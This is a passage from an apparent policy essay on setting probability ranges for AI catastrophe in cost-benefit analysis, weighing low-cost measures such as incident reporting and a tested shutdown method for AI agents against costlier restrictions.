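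The size of the loss also needs a range. If the loss were ten times as large under both the no-new-rules and testing options, testing would be best only if the probability of catastrophe were between about 0.5% and 12%. The advisers' estimates of 10% and 46% would then lead to different policies. Extinction would be worse still, so the experts' estimates of its probability can't simply be used in a table built for a smaller disaster.

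Ranges can also mislead, because readers may treat the midpoint as the real estimate and the true probability may lie outside the range. Officials should therefore explain what evidence each range is based on and what would make them change it. For an incident caused by AI agents, they could start with reports of near misses. They have much less evidence about an AI catastrophe, so a range that reflects their uncertainty might run from well under 0.01% to more than 10%.

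A range that wide can't show whether a restriction that gives up a lot is justified. Sunstein's two questions would still support measures that could prevent a great deal of harm and give up little, such as incident reporting or a tested way to shut agents down. For measures that give up more, ministers would have to decide how much of AI's possible benefit they are willing to lose for protection against a danger whose probability they don't know.
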